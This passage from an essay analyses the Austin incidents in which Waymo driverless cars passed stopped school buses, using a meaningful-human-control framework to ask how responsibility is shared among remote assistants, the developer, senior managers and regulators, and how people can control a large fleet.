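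Waymo was both the developer and the operating company, and as the developer it decided what would happen after a "No". The car was already stopped, so a wrong "Yes" would have delayed an empty vehicle briefly, while a wrong "No" could have killed a child. Claims Journal reported that in another of the violations the Austin school district documented, a Waymo car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

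Because the consequences are so unequal, the car should need stronger evidence to go than to stay. Requiring a second assistant to agree, for example, would have been a sensible safeguard. All seven companies in a US Senate inquiry claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but Senator Markey's office (2026) concluded that the Austin case casts doubt on this. Waymo's engineers have to explain why a single word was enough to override the car's own sensors, unless those sensors had lost sight of the signals.

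As the operating company, Waymo had good reason to doubt that its software update had worked. The school district had told NHTSA of five more incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had made the update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo refused to halt its service during school bus hours. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman quotes the head of the district's police, who said that the company disagreed with the district's risk assessment. Waymo could have been right to disagree, since it believed that the updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers did. But after five incidents had followed a correction, it should have restricted the cars near school buses or published the evidence that they were safe there.

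The framework also identifies a role that may have been vacant. Waymo's recall report describes decisions by a Field Safety Committee and a Safety Board, but mentions no shift manager or anyone else who could keep cars away from school buses on a particular morning. If nobody had that authority, the senior managers who left the role empty are responsible for the gap. If someone did, that person should explain why the cars kept running.

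NHTSA had opened an inquiry in October and asked for more details by 20 January, eight days after the incident on East Oltorf Street. It therefore shares some responsibility for the pace of the response, although it was right to collect evidence before imposing a remedy. The school district had the best evidence, from cameras on its buses, but it had no authority over Waymo and could do little more than pass on what it knew and ask for a halt, which it did.

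The five human drivers who passed the bus also broke the law. Their conduct may have misled the assistant, but it does not excuse Waymo's, because the law required each vehicle to stop regardless of what the others did.

If the assistant alone were to blame, Waymo could retrain or dismiss that person and change nothing else, and the next assistant would get the same question about the next bus. Under the framework, Waymo would also have to improve the question, require more evidence before the car moves, and restrict the service until it had shown that the changes worked. These measures would help even if the investigation found that the assistant had been careless, because another assistant will eventually be careless too.

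Later events support this wider response. On 14 January, two days after the incident, the district reported that another Waymo car had passed a bus, this time on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) reports that a further incident on 25 March became part of the federal investigation. Neither report establishes that a remote assistant was involved, so the causes may differ, and a company that blamed its assistant for the first incident would have had little reason to investigate whether they did.

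### Does this add anything to human factors engineering?

A human factors engineer might find most of this familiar. Calvert and colleagues rely heavily on human factors, the study of what people can and cannot do, applied to the design of tools and jobs. They report that unmanned aircraft have had roughly 100 times as many accidents as piloted general aviation, mainly because of poorly designed controls and displays. They also quote operators of ships that hold their position automatically, who described the work as "99% boredom and 1% panic". Calvert and Zgonnikov concede that nobody needs MHC to notice the problems they discuss.

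The objection is largely right about time and ability, because human factors research supplies the evidence for those two columns of the table and MHC adds little to them. The objection is less convincing for duties and authority. An experiment could show that assistants need eight seconds to recognise a school bus on a screen, but not whether a company may give them only three, or who must explain the result to a child's parents.

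Two Boeing 737 Max crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, show how the two approaches fit together. The pilots did not know that a new automatic control system was on board. Human factors research explains why they failed to correct it in time, while tracing explains why responsibility for the system stayed with those who had installed it without telling them. The ordinary idea that ignorance can be an excuse leads to the same conclusion, so the example does not prove that MHC is indispensable, but it does show that even a complete account of what people can do does not settle what they owe each other.

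### Does it leave anyone in charge?

Calvert's framework includes users, designers, trainers, regulators and society. If all of them exert some control, each can blame the others after a crash. An operating company might even welcome a diagram that makes its responsibility look small.

To avoid this, the company should assign each duty to one role, even when several people contribute to the outcome. In the Austin case, the assistant had to answer carefully, the developer had to decide how the car would use the answer, and senior managers had to decide whether to keep the service running. One party's failure does not lessen another's. Senior managers hold any duty the company has not assigned. Society should not hold any duties, because nobody can question society after a crash or tell it to do better.

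If each duty is assigned to one named person, a company could make a junior employee responsible for stopping unsafe cars, but make clear that stopping them would end the employee's career. That would create a moral crumple zone before any crash had happened. The authority condition offers some protection, because an assignment without real authority would not count, and the duty would return to the manager who made the assignment. A court would still need evidence of what happened to employees who had used their authority before.

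### Can anyone control thousands of cars?

In February 2026, Waymo's 3,000 cars drove more than four million miles a week. No one could watch all those cars, let alone understand every decision their software made. If the framework required that, it would effectively ban driverless fleets.

A framework based on meaningful human control requires people to control the decisions that affect many cars at once, such as which software they run, where they go, and when they stop. Some of this control is easier with a large fleet. Suppose an error occurs once in a million miles. A single Waymo car would make it about once in 14 years, but the fleet would make it about four times a week. A manager who receives good reports could therefore discover a pattern that no individual driver would live long enough to notice. A large fleet also makes a slow response more dangerous. St-Pierre (2026) reports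 in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that NHTSA's November inquiry into the school bus repair covers nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns.

Fleet-level control will not help when a remote assistant receives too many requests at once, or when a car's software makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty. Senator Markey's office argues that a vehicle without a safety driver needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance, because nobody on board can correct an error. When a company cannot meet the four conditions for its staff, it should run fewer cars or narrow their ODD until it can.

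Driverless metros show that this can work, and how much it can require. Copenhagen has run driverless trains since 2002, with a control room that monitors them continuously. Calvert and colleagues know of no major accident on any automated metro in which a failure of the automation was the main cause. But metro companies keep people and other traffic off the tracks, and many put doors between the platform and the train. A taxi company cannot close off city streets this way, but it can narrow the conditions in which its cars run, as Waymo did when it stopped driving on freeways.

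Some crashes will still happen after everyone has met these conditions. A company may have tested its software well, employed enough staff and responded promptly to every warning, and its car may still hit someone in a way nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The framework would specify who has to explain the crash and revise the design, but it would not assign blame. The victim's compensation would have to come from insurance or liability without fault.
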